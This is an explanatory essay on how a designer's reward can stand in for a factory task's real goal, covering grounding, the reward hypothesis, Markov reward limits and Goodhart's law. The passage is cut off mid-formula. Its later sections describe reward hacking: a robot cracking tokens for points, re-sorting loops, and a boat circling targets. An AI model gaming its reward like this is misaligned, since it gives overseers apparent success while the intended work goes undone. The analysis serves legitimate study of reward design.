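# How a Designer's Numerical Reward Can Replace the Real Goal of a Factory Task, and What This Has to Do with the Grounding Problem

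## A sorting robot, its score, and the problem of what symbols mean

People who want a computer to do a job usually have to express the job as a number. A route finder works with minutes or kilometres, a chess program with an evaluation of the board, and a factory robot may work with points that it gains or loses. The number a system receives for what it does is its reward. A human designer usually writes the reward function, the rule that turns situations and actions into rewards. Some engineers use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and have the machine keep the total low. The reward is meant to represent the intended goal, which is what the people who set the task want to happen in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down.

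This way of working raises a practical problem and a philosophical one. The practical problem is that the reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the intended goal, and the system can increase its reward without getting closer to that goal. The philosophical one is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a machine can have meaning for the machine itself and not only for the people who read them. In February 2022 a hobbyist's robotics blog discussed both problems together in a series of short posts about a simulated sorting robot. The posts are unsigned, and their author wrote the game, the scoring and later the program that played it, so they are weak evidence about real factories. They are useful because they state an argument in very few steps, with hardly any hedging, which makes it easy to see where each step could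 fail.

### The game

The first version, *3a1d Programming an assembly line robot* (19 February 2022), describes a video game in which the player steers a robot that sorts incoming tokens. The robot can walk, pick up or put down a token, and charge its battery at a spot low on the screen. A token on the wrong outgoing conveyor creates error costs, and costs grow fast if the battery falls below a threshold. The player has to keep the total cost low.

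Nobody programmed the robot to do anything, so it stands still when the game starts. The blogger presents this as a deliberate choice. In what the post calls bottom-up robotics, a programmer writes a program that tells the robot how to do the task. Here the work went instead into the scoring function inside the game engine, which converts every action into a number. The blogger calls this function a "virtual referee", or a critic, and says that it contains the game's artificial intelligence.

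*3a1e Improved production line robot* (2022), posted a day later, presents the version that the rest of the argument depends on. New tokens now arrive on the left in random order, and the robot has to sort them by colour onto the outgoing lines on the right. The scoring uses rewards, where the first version used costs. The robot loses 4 points for putting a token in the wrong bin, and it also loses points if it keeps walking when its energy is low. A box on the screen shows elapsed time, energy, the number of picks and the total reward. In the blogger's sample run, a person controlled the robot with the arrow keys. It made 16 picks in 92 seconds, or one every 5.75 seconds, and finished with a score of 11.

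The blogger proposes playing the game with a planner, a program that searches possible action sequences and picks the one with the highest computed reward. Starting from the current state of the game, the planner simulates different sequences of moves and adds up the reward for each. It then carries out the best sequence, or only the first move of it before searching again. Control engineers call the second variant model predictive control, a method the blogger mentions by name. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With four directions of movement, there are 1,048,576 (4 to the power of 10) different sequences of ten moves, so a practical planner uses the scores it computes along the way to drop poor branches early.

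The blogger thinks that the four numbers in the box, plus one variable for the action (0 for left, 1 for up and so on), are enough information for this. That seems hasty, because the box holds neither the robot's position nor the colour of the token it is carrying, and two situations with the same four numbers can require opposite moves. A planner can use the four numbers alone to rank outcomes only because it tries its moves in the game engine, which keeps track of positions and colours.

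Still, the blogger reports in *3a1f Reward maximization in a production line* (2022), also from 20 February, that the method works. A 30-line Python solver plays without a mistake, outperforms a human operator and regularly visits the charging station. The blogger credits the charging trips to the reward function, which deducts points for walking on a low battery, and not to any intelligence on board the robot. This is one person's account of a program playing that person's own game, but the result is unsurprising, because search works well on small, fully simulated games with a clear score.

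A designer could also have used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect more reward. The system would play the game many times, and the training procedure would adjust it based on the results. This produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In this game, a policy might amount to "carry red tokens to the top line, and go to the charger when energy is low", though a trained neural network wouldn't contain the rule in written form. Unlike a planner, which computes rewards each time it makes a decision, a trained policy can run with the referee switched off because it needs the reward only during training.

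### The argument

Taken together, the posts contain an argument that one can set out as follows.

1. A computer cannot handle the task "sort the tokens by colour and put them in the right place" as people mean it. The blogger describes this original domain as "hard or even not possible to understand by a computer".
2. A computer can handle integers. It can store them, compare them and search for actions that make them larger.
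3. The referee turns everything the robot does into integers.
4. So the task is now one that a computer can solve.
5. What exactly the robot does is therefore unimportant, and only the measured reward matters.

The first step is stronger than it needs to be. For the referee to deduct 4 points, some code has to compare the token's colour with the line it landed on. A computer running that code is already applying the rule "this colour goes there", and it can do so because the engine created the token and has its colour in memory as a value. So the colours in this game were data before anyone wrote a score. The computer lacks what people add without noticing when they say "sort these", for instance that nobody should break the tokens, or that the point of sorting is to let someone at the other end of the line rely on the result. The first step holds if it is about these unstated additions.

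More goes wrong in step 4. In step 1 "the task" means sorting, but by step 4 it means making a number large. These are the same task only if the runs with the highest scores are also the runs in which the sorting came out as people wanted. The argument needs this premise, but the blogger does not state it, and steps 1 to 3 do not guarantee it. It may well be true of the little game, where a planner that never misplaces a token also gets a high score. But it has to be checked for each reward function, since a program may find ways of collecting points that the designer never thought of.

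It is easy to miss because the blogger writes that the scoring "translates" the task into a score, and a good translation is supposed to keep what mattered in the original.

### "The only thing who cares is the measured reward"

The blogger states the conclusion in those words, and the slip in the English is lucky because it leaves unclear who is supposed to care. The sentence could be about the program, the people who watch it, or what deserves to count.

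As a claim about the program, it says that the reward alone decides which actions get chosen. For a planner this is close to true by construction. The designer built it to rank action sequences by total reward, so when two sequences earn the same total it has no basis for preferring either, however much a person would mind the difference. (A real planner also has a limited search and some rule for breaking ties, so its choices depend on those as well. Neither brings the intended goal back in.)

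As a claim about people, it means that they will judge the work only by the total. The blogger leans towards this view when writing that a finished run is easy to judge because all the quality criteria are available as integers. That may be true inside the game, where there is no customer and nobody will ever open a bin. In a factory somebody will open the bin, and the owner can still notice a red part among the blue ones, however the planner ranks its options. Whether people come to judge by the number alone depends on the workplace, on who has time to look and on who gets blamed, so it can't be determined from the code.

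The last possibility is that nothing but the score ought to count. The blogger comes close to this view in the post of 19 February, writing that "Only actions which are generating low costs are sense making." If that were literally true, a scoring function could never contain an error. For example, if the designer had typed +4 for a wrong bin instead of −4, filling the wrong bins would be the correct way to do the job. But the blogger also reports that the performance evaluation improved between the first version and the second, and a scoring rule can only improve by some standard other than the score it gives out.

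So the claim about the program can be true while the other two are false. A machine that marks multiple-choice exams responds only to pencil marks in boxes, but it does not follow that teachers look only at those marks, let alone that they should. The blogger has good grounds for the claim about the program, but the wording of the conclusion makes it easy to accept the other two claims as well.

### Two ways to score 11

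The sample run shows how much goes missing between the task and the number. The blogger does not state what a correct placement earns, though something must earn points or the total could not be above zero. Assume that it earns 1 point, that each of the 16 picks ended in a placement, and that the energy deductions come in whole points. Write *r* for the number of right placements, *w* for the wrong ones and *e* for the points lost to low energy. Then

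*r* + *w* = 16

*r* − 4*w* − *e* = 11

Putting 16 − *w* in place of *r* in the second line gives 5*w* + *e* = 5, and this has exactly two solutions in whole numbers:

| | Right placements | Wrong placements | Energy points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 15 | 1 | 0 | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| Second history | 16 | 0 | 5 | 16 − 5 = 11 |

In one run, a token went out on the wrong line. In the other, every token was sorted correctly, but the robot spent some time walking around on a low battery. Someone waiting for the tokens would care a good deal about which of these happened, but couldn't tell from the score of 11. The other entries in the box are little help. The pick count is 16 in both runs, and the clock could read 92 seconds in both. If the energy figure shows the current charge, it may be the same for a robot that ran low and then recharged as for one that never ran low.

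The number of histories that could produce the same score depends on the assumed point values. If a correct placement earned 2 points, the same reasoning would give 6*w* + *e* = 21, and a score of 11 could result from zero, one, two or three misplaced tokens.

In the score's defence, any score discards information, and the designer has chosen to treat two runs with equal totals as equally good. The −4 reflects the designer's choice about how much a sorting error matters. Under the assumed values, a misplaced token forfeits the 1 point it would have earned and loses another 4, so the reward function treats one sorting error as equal to five points' worth of walking on a low battery. That rate is acceptable for coloured tokens in a game, but it would be absurd if the tokens were medicines. The designer would then set a much larger penalty, and the two runs would no longer tie.

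But the reason for the change would come from knowing what a wrong medicine does to a patient. That information was not in the old score, so a planner would not have found it even by maximising that score perfectly. Showing errors and energy losses separately would let a human reader tell the runs apart. The designer would still have to choose how many points of energy an error is worth if the planner ranks whole runs by one total.

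### What "grounding" means

The blogger has a word for what the referee does. The game is "grounded", and in the post of 20 February grounding means converting the picture on the screen, 320 by 200 pixels, into the short list of variables in the box. That is 64,000 pixels reduced to four numbers. Four days later, in *3d2 Grounding with a cost function* (2022), the blogger connected this to the symbol grounding problem by name. The post asks the reader to imagine a robot with motors, sensors and a battery pack, next to a supercomputer with every programming tool installed. The robot does not move a step, because nobody has yet turned the robot's problem into a computational one. Grounding fills the gap in two moves. A feature of the situation becomes a variable, so that a robot 50 cm from its goal has "distance to goal" = 50. A formula then turns the variable into a cost, here 50/100 = 0.5,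 and the robot has won when the cost reaches zero. (This number, too, covers many situations. Every spot on a circle of 50 cm around the goal costs 0.5, including any that lie behind a wall.)

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the name "grounding problem" for a different problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) started from the idea that a computer program manipulates symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, never on what they stand for. People can interpret the symbols as referring to horses or conveyor belts, but that interpretation is in their heads, just as the meaning of a printed book is in its readers' heads. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

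Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from it alone would look up one string of unfamiliar characters, find another, look those up in turn, and never reach what any of them means. Harnad thought this task difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because codebreakers manage something like it with the help of a first language and their knowledge of the world. He considered it impossible for a learner with no first language, whose position he thought was closer to that of a purely symbolic program. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to sensory representations, including learned detectors that pick out the features that distinguish a horse from everything else. Philosophers have argued ever since over what would count as success.

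The cost function does not help answer Harnad's question, because it exchanges one symbol for another. A human reader can tell from the label "distance to goal" what the 50 refers to, but the program would run the same way if the programmer renamed the variable "x7" throughout. A cost function is a sensible answer to the blogger's question, which is how to give a computer a problem it can work on.

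Harnad wrote in a footnote that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who model the mind and not for artificial intelligence in general. If a program performs as its builders want, there is no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it. He added that grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. On this view, the 30-line solver could sort perfectly for years without solving the symbol grounding problem. A robot whose symbols did have meaning for it would still need somebody to tell it which colour goes on which line and how bad a mistake is.

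The blog has since changed how it uses the word "grounding". By December 2025, in *Computation vs communication in robotics* (2025), it treated grounding as a matter of language between people and robots. The post credits Harnad with the principle and traces it to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a language game. An operator tells the robot to move until it reaches the wall and then stop, and the robot wins the game if it does so. This is a loose reading of Harnad, whose paper cites Wittgenstein on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one, and whose proposed solution relies on the senses. In May 2026, *Grounded language in a nutshell* (2026) listed three things that grounding can refer to, none of which involves a score: a link between sensor data and text, between the robot's internal structure and its surroundings, or between a low-level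 and a high-level description of a problem.

The blog still used a numerical score in January 2026. *Taqging based evaluation functions* (2026) proposes first describing the state of a game in words, with tags such as "balance_stable" or "left_foot_front" for a walking robot, and then calculating the score from the tags. The blogger argues that people find it easier to put what they know about a task into a list of words than into mathematics. That is probably true, and tags might make a reward function easier to read and correct, but somebody still has to decide how many points a tag such as "balance_stable" is worth.

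## The case that a score is what makes a task solvable

The blogger's best point is that an algorithm needs a defined problem before it can start. In the 50 cm example from *3d2 Grounding with a cost function*, the division by 100 contributes nothing, because anything that reduces 50/100 to zero also reduces 50 to zero. The computer does need the ordering, in which closer is better.

In March 2022 the blogger went further and argued that inventing a contest is harder than winning it. The blogger's example was micromouse, a competition in which small robots race through a maze, and which the blogger considers a bigger milestone for robotics than neural networks. Once there was a maze, a robot and a time in seconds, many people could build a robot that coped, a step the blogger calls trivial. The 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, is a similar case. Its legal moves and target arrangement can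 be described in fewer than 30 lines of code, and a solver can then find the moves that reach the target. The blogger thinks robots struggle to grasp a bottle because nobody has written such a description for that task.

This argument conflates a goal with a model of what each move does. The 30 lines contain both, while the cost of 0.5 contains only a goal. It ranks 40 cm above 50 cm but does not specify which motor command gets the robot from one to the other. To use a score, a system needs either a model it can search or a world in which it can try actions and observe the resulting scores.

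A job can also be defined without a score. A conventional sorting machine follows the instruction "if red, top line", and some robots learn by copying demonstrations. The blogger would have a much stronger case with the narrower claim that a score is hard to avoid when nobody can say in advance which actions will do the job, so the machine has to find them by search or by trial and error.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) separates the problem of optimising a reward from that of where the reward comes from, and argues that the field has neglected the second. Programs that play the board game Go receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until then, but even this simple reward took some work to define. Human players do not fully agree on when a game is over and who has won, so programmers had to adopt a special rule set that gives every game a computable result. For the car-racing game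 Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers first rewarded progress along the track. They found that a car behind a fast opponent would learn to follow it safely and collect points, so they added a reward for overtaking.

OpenAI's engineers trained a system to play the team game Dota 2 using a reward that combined many signals from the game, with weights chosen by people who knew Dota well. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using a reward to define a task and using it to make the task quicker to learn. Winning and losing already defined the task in Dota, so the experts' signals mostly served to make it much easier to solve.

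### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, turned this working habit into a general claim called the reward hypothesis. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. The hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The sum is the total over the whole run. "Expected" means that possible totals are averaged according to their probability, so a coin flip between 0 and 10 points is worth the same as a certain 5.

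The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe that anyone who accepts both this definition and the reward hypothesis should conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a related but bolder claim, about abilities as well as goals. It proposes that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities could all arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats would have to recognise nuts, climb and remember where it buried them. Lecture slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment, which is the best way to read it. A sorting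 robot would not learn to talk however long it spent avoiding the 4-point penalty, because nothing in its environment requires talking. The argument about factory tasks depends only on the older hypothesis that a reward can express the goal.

### "Grounded" rewards

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses the blogger's word "grounded" in yet another sense, to describe rewards. It contrasts human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a system's proposed action without waiting to see what happens, with grounded rewards, which it defines as "signals that arise from the environment itself". A health assistant might earn reward based on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a system that designs materials might earn it based on a measured tensile strength.

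On Silver and Sutton's account, people as well as instruments can supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies one, because the report measures a consequence of the recipe, but an expert who grades the recipe on paper does not. In a sorting plant, a supervisor's opinion of a proposed sorting plan would be prejudgement, while the number of red parts that a customer finds among the blue ones would be grounded.

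Here, a reward counts as grounded if it depends on what the action did. Harnad and the blogger use the word differently. A measured heart rate can still be ungrounded in Harnad's sense, because it may be only a number to the machine. The blogger's costs count as grounded whether or not anyone measured a result.

The best argument for scores is Silver and Sutton's reason for wanting rewards based on measured results. When the reward is a rater's opinion, a system isn't properly rewarded for strategies the rater undervalues, so the rater's understanding limits how good the system can become. Measuring the result removes that limit. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs created by people. It then generated a hundred million more, too many for any teacher to grade, by working with a formal proving system. They write that it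 became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

They also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered closed problems with a precisely defined reward but did not make the leap to open-ended problems where the rewards seem ill-defined. AlphaProof's task is closer to the closed kind, because a proof is either valid or invalid.

Measuring the results still leaves someone to choose the weights. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals to suit what the user asks for. A request to "improve my fitness" might become some function of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would be used to correct the function. That moves the designer's judgement to the user, who at least sees the results. (Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has replied that the proposal leaves open how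 to keep such a system's aims in line with people's.)

### A factory turned into a score

The closest thing to the blogger's game in the research literature is Factorio, a much larger game in which players mine ore, build machines and connect them into increasingly complex production lines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns it into a test for language models, which play by writing short Python programs. In one version, the models are told to build the largest factory possible.

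Like "sort the tokens", that instruction is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what makes a factory large. Hopkins and colleagues define this using the game's price system. The production score is the total value of everything the factory has made, and items that need longer production chains have higher prices. In one example from the paper, a plastics factory's raw resources alone would score 224, but the factory turns them into 40 plastic bars a minute and scores 352. A second measure, milestones, counts each new kind of item the system makes and each technology it researches.

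The production score and the milestone count can differ widely in how large a gap they show between two models. In the open-ended version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median production score of 293,206, more than five times Llama-3.3-70B's 54,998, but their milestone counts were 28 and 26. Someone who saw only the milestones would think the two models about equally good at running a factory. Hopkins and colleagues note that the production score "is affected by exploitation", presumably meaning that a system can accumulate points by repeating whatever already scores, while milestones show how much of the game it has explored.

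The other version of the test sets 24 tasks, each with an exact target, such as 16 plastic bars in a 60-second check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models, completing 7 tasks. Those models are long out of date, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do. But it counts against the blogger's remark that solving a defined contest is trivial, because the targets Claude missed were as well defined as the ones it hit. A precise score let the researchers see exactly where the models failed and let the models keep trying, but building the production lines was still difficult.

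### What the 4 points decide

Defenders of reward functions make a good case that the numbers, which can look arbitrary, precisely define what an instruction in words leaves open.

Suppose again that a token in the right place earns 1 point and a token in the wrong place loses 4. A camera reads the colours, and under poor light it is sometimes unsure. Let *p* be the chance that the robot has the colour right, and suppose that leaving a token alone scores 0. The expected reward for placing it is then

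*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−4) = 5*p* − 4

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.8. So the two numbers contain an instruction: place the token if you are more than 80% sure of its colour, and otherwise leave it. "Sort carefully" contains no such figure. For a penalty of *c* points the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), so a designer who was sorting medicines and wanted 99% certainty would set the penalty at 99.

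The threshold depends on every number in the rule. If an unsorted token also loses a point, because someone has to deal with it later, placing it is better than leaving it whenever 5*p* − 4 is greater than −1, and the threshold drops to 0.6. In the blogger's game this uncertainty doesn't arise, because the planner searches with an engine that already stores every colour.

Researchers now use the same arithmetic to decide when a language model should admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model, in the test question, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With *t* = 0.8 the penalty is 4, as it was for the tokens. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The paper also concedes that the ideal penalty would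 reflect the real harm a mistake does, which is impractical to work out because it varies with the problem, the application and the users.

Specifying a score does not guarantee that a system will act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence hardly changed when researchers varied the penalty for wrong answers. This is reasonable, since a larger penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right. But the models also failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. They would have scored higher by abstaining whenever their stated confidence fell below the threshold set by the penalty, especially when the penalty was 10 or more.

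A planner cannot make this mistake, because it chooses by comparing expected rewards. A trained system has to learn the comparison, and if the penalty was always 4 in training, it may learn only the threshold for that penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), from ByteDance and two universities, presents a method motivated by this limitation. The method trains a single model to accept an accuracy target in the prompt, such as 80% or 95%, and to answer as often as it can while staying at least that accurate. The team claims to be the first to do this.

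### A rule that no reward can express

So far the scores have expressed, at least roughly, what somebody wanted. The reward hypothesis is the larger claim that some score could always do so. Abel and colleagues tested that claim mathematically for the standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning, called a Markov reward. It depends only on the current state (the description of the situation available to the system) and the current action, not on what happened earlier.

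Consider the rule "send red tokens to either line, but always to the same one". A factory might well want this, so that whoever empties the bins knows where to look. Suppose that red tokens reach the robot from two feeds, left and right, in equal numbers, and that the state records only the token's colour and its feed. A Markov reward can then assign four numbers. A red token from the left feed earns *a* if it goes to the top line and *b* if it goes to the bottom line. One from the right feed earns *c* for top and *d* for bottom. There are four policies, and each has a total for one token from each feed:

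| Left-feed tokens go to | Right-feed tokens go to | Total | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | top | *a* + *c* | yes |
| bottom | bottom | *b* + *d* | yes |
| top | bottom | *a* + *d* | no |
| bottom | top | *b* + *c* | no |

The scores of the two policies that follow the rule add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the scores of the two that break it. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the first total would be larger than the second. The totals are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works. Abel and colleagues give the equivalent example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

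A practical engineer might not see this as a problem. Setting *a* and *c* to 1 and the other two to 0 sends every red token to the top line, which satisfies the rule. A designer who is content with one acceptable policy can always reward the robot for each action that agrees with it. But that reward leaves out the fact that either line is acceptable, which may matter if the top line jams.

The problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial worlds, most with four states and three actions, and defined each task as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward that expressed them, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all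 of them. A designer who doesn't know which factory hall a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write one reward function for it, even if writing one for each hall would be easy.

### Adding memory

The obvious reply is to let the robot remember which line took the last red token. If the state also records this, the designer can give 1 point for using that line again and nothing for switching. Both consistent policies then earn the maximum, and the inconsistent ones earn less. The reward is still a single number that depends only on the current state and action, but the state now includes the line used last.

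This works for many rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't had it yet. The paper describes algorithms that let a system learn for itself what it needs to keep track of. Other researchers write the memory down as a small diagram of stages, called a reward machine. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach the market. The machine records which stage the miner has reached and gives a reward only at the end, 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum.

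Adding memory can require a very large number of states if the designer doesn't know what to record. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), the number of states can grow as (original number of states + number of actions) to the power of the number of steps remembered. With 10 states, 4 actions and a memory of ten steps, that is 14 to the power of 10, or roughly 289 billion. The paper deals with aims that have different time horizons, as when a shift manager cares about today's output and a maintenance engineer about the robot's condition in five years. In that case one additional number per aim is enough. The red-token task needed one additional fact, but the designer found it by understanding the rule, and would have needed the same understanding to write the rule into an ordinary program.

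### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is a record of what was observed and done. The first four of the five conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

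1. Completeness: given any two histories, the person with the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not allowed.
2. Transitivity: if a full bin is better than a half-full one, and a half-full bin is better than an empty one, then the full bin is better than the empty one.
3. Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers a sorted bin to a charged battery should also prefer a coin flip between a sorted bin and a power cut to a coin flip between a charged battery and a power cut.
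4. Continuity: between a best, a middling and a worst outcome there is always a break-even gamble. At some odds, a chance of the best with a risk of the worst is exactly as good as the middling outcome for certain.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. It can never reverse which is better.

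If preferences meet all five, there is a Markov reward, with suitable discount factors, whose expected total ranks everything in the same order. If they break any of the five, there is none. The value of a history then has a simple form:

value of a history = reward for its first step + γ × value of the rest

The reward is also unique apart from its scale, so doubling every number or dividing it by 100 makes no difference.

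The rule about red tokens fails the fifth condition. It is better to send the second token to the same line as the first, whether top or bottom, so the first step can reverse the preference about the second. If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists, but it is the change in the value of the entire history so far, and computing it can require remembering all of that history. This is a more general form of the memory reply.

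Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the system's goals from its designer's, and show that their result holds for the designer's goals too. The designer may observe more than the robot does, and the reward can reflect this, but the designer's preferences are still about histories of observations. If parts are cracking inside a closed bin and nothing in the designer's record shows it, the history with cracked parts is the same as the one without, so the reward can't reflect a preference between them.

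### Several aims at once

People are most likely to resist the completeness and continuity conditions, because real tasks usually have more than one aim. For example, a plant's managers may want to sort as many tokens as possible while averaging no more than one error per shift. Plan A sorts 100 tokens with one error, plan B sorts 90 with one error, and plan C sorts 120 with three. A is better than B, and C is unacceptable. If the managers choose between A and C by flipping a weighted coin each morning, any chance of C, however small, pushes the average above one error and makes the mixture worse than B. With no chance of C, the mixture is simply A, which is better than B. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

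Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis does not cover goals of this type. This is mathematically correct, but excluding these goals is a slightly odd way to defend a claim about everything people mean by goals, since many contracts set a maximum error rate.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues pressed the objection, replying to Silver and colleagues, who had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues accept this, but point out that an agent maximizing a weighted sum may never choose a compromise. Imagine that a robot has three settings. The fast one scores 10 for speed and 0 for accuracy, the careful one 0 and 10, and the balanced one 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced setting gets a total of 4 and one of the extremes gets at least 5.

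This example rules out weighted sums, but not every single-number score. A designer could reward the robot at the end of the shift with the lower of its two scores. The balanced setting would then get 4, while the other two would get 0. So a supporter of scores can answer the example with a better formula, but it requires either waiting until the end of the shift or keeping running totals.

Absolute priorities are harder to capture in a single number. If no number of sorted tokens could justify any additional risk of crushing someone's hand, there is no exchange rate between tokens and risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity condition and gives a simple test for when preferences need a reward with two components, where the system compares safety first and uses tokens only to break ties. It also shows that the best policies under such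 a reward keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single number. When the designer has only a finite list of plans to rank, a single number with a large enough penalty for injuries produces the same ranking, but someone has to know how large the penalty must be. Few factories would want safety to have absolute priority, though, because a robot that put every reduction in risk ahead of all sorting would probably never move.

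Vamplew and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system given only totals lacks the information it needs to adjust when priorities change. If the plant switches from coloured tokens to medicines and the penalty rises from 4 to 99, past results can be rescored only if the record lists errors and energy losses rather than just the total of 11.

The deepest version of the objection is that some aims cannot be compared at all. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules such goals out, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what a system should do. The objection matters less for sorting in a factory than for sentencing in a court, because a factory owner who chooses a machine setting has to trade speed against accuracy whether or not the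 two are comparable in any deeper sense. Writing the trade down at least lets other people see it and object.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with what they make easy to compute than with what they can express. Because rewards add up step by step, a planner can compare half-finished plans, and a learning system can improve from one step to the next without waiting for the end of the shift. Abel and colleagues found an efficient procedure that takes a task and either produces a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. In a small grid world with a slippery floor, a program learned to keep well clear of a fire more quickly with a reward made this way than with the usual +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for the fire. But to run the procedure for a task of this kind, the designer must supply a full description of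 the environment and a list of all the acceptable policies, and a designer who could write that list for a sorting line would already know how to do the sorting.

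## The case that optimising the score loses the goal

A designer usually chooses a score because it tracked the intended goal in the runs they had seen or imagined. But a planner or training procedure searches for the runs with the highest scores, which may look nothing like the ones the designer had in mind.

A few invented numbers can show this in the sorting game. Keep the rule that a right placement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, and suppose that the robot's gripper cracks some tokens when it closes too fast. Nothing in the score depends on cracks. In a run of fixed length the robot can work carefully or fast:

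| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sorted | 16 | 24 |
| On the right line | 16 | 23 |
| On the wrong line | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 16 | 23 − 4 = 19 |
| Damaged, among those on the right line | 0 | 9 |
| Usable tokens | 16 | 14 |

A planner that compares the two runs picks the fast one, which earns three more points and delivers two fewer usable tokens.

Testing the score beforehand might not have helped. Suppose someone had run the robot at lower speeds, so that it sorted 10, 12 or 14 tokens, and compared the score with the contents of the bins. The two would have agreed every time, because the gripper would never have closed fast enough to crack anything.

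A penalty of *d* points for each cracked token would lower the fast run's score to 19 − 9*d*, which is less than 16 when *d* is greater than 1/3. For this repair to work, the designer has to know that tokens crack, and something has to detect the cracks.

### Earning the same point twice

The robot could do much worse than this if the rules let it score again by picking up a sorted token and putting it back. It could sort one token at the pace of the blogger's sample run, then spend the rest of the 92 seconds lifting that token and putting it back once every 2 seconds. It would have time for 43 repeats, so it would finish with 44 points and one sorted token. The blogger does not say whether the game allows this. A conveyor that carried sorted tokens out of reach would prevent it.

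Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recount two well-known cases of loops like this one in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In a simulated boat race, the designers added rewards for hitting targets along the course, and the system learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap. In a 1998 experiment, a system steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

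Anyone watching the robot would notice the re-sorting loop within a minute. The fast run is harder to catch because it looks like good work until someone checks what is in the bins.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the name covers four different kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

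Regressional Goodhart comes from chance error. Suppose that a plant tries out fifty robots for a day and buys the one with the highest count of usable tokens, as recorded by a camera that sometimes miscounts. The winner is probably a good robot, but it probably also benefited from lucky miscounts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the disappointment. If the true results and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and the errors average out to zero, then

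expected true result = average + (score − average) × *V*<sub>goal</sub> / (*V*<sub>goal</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub>)

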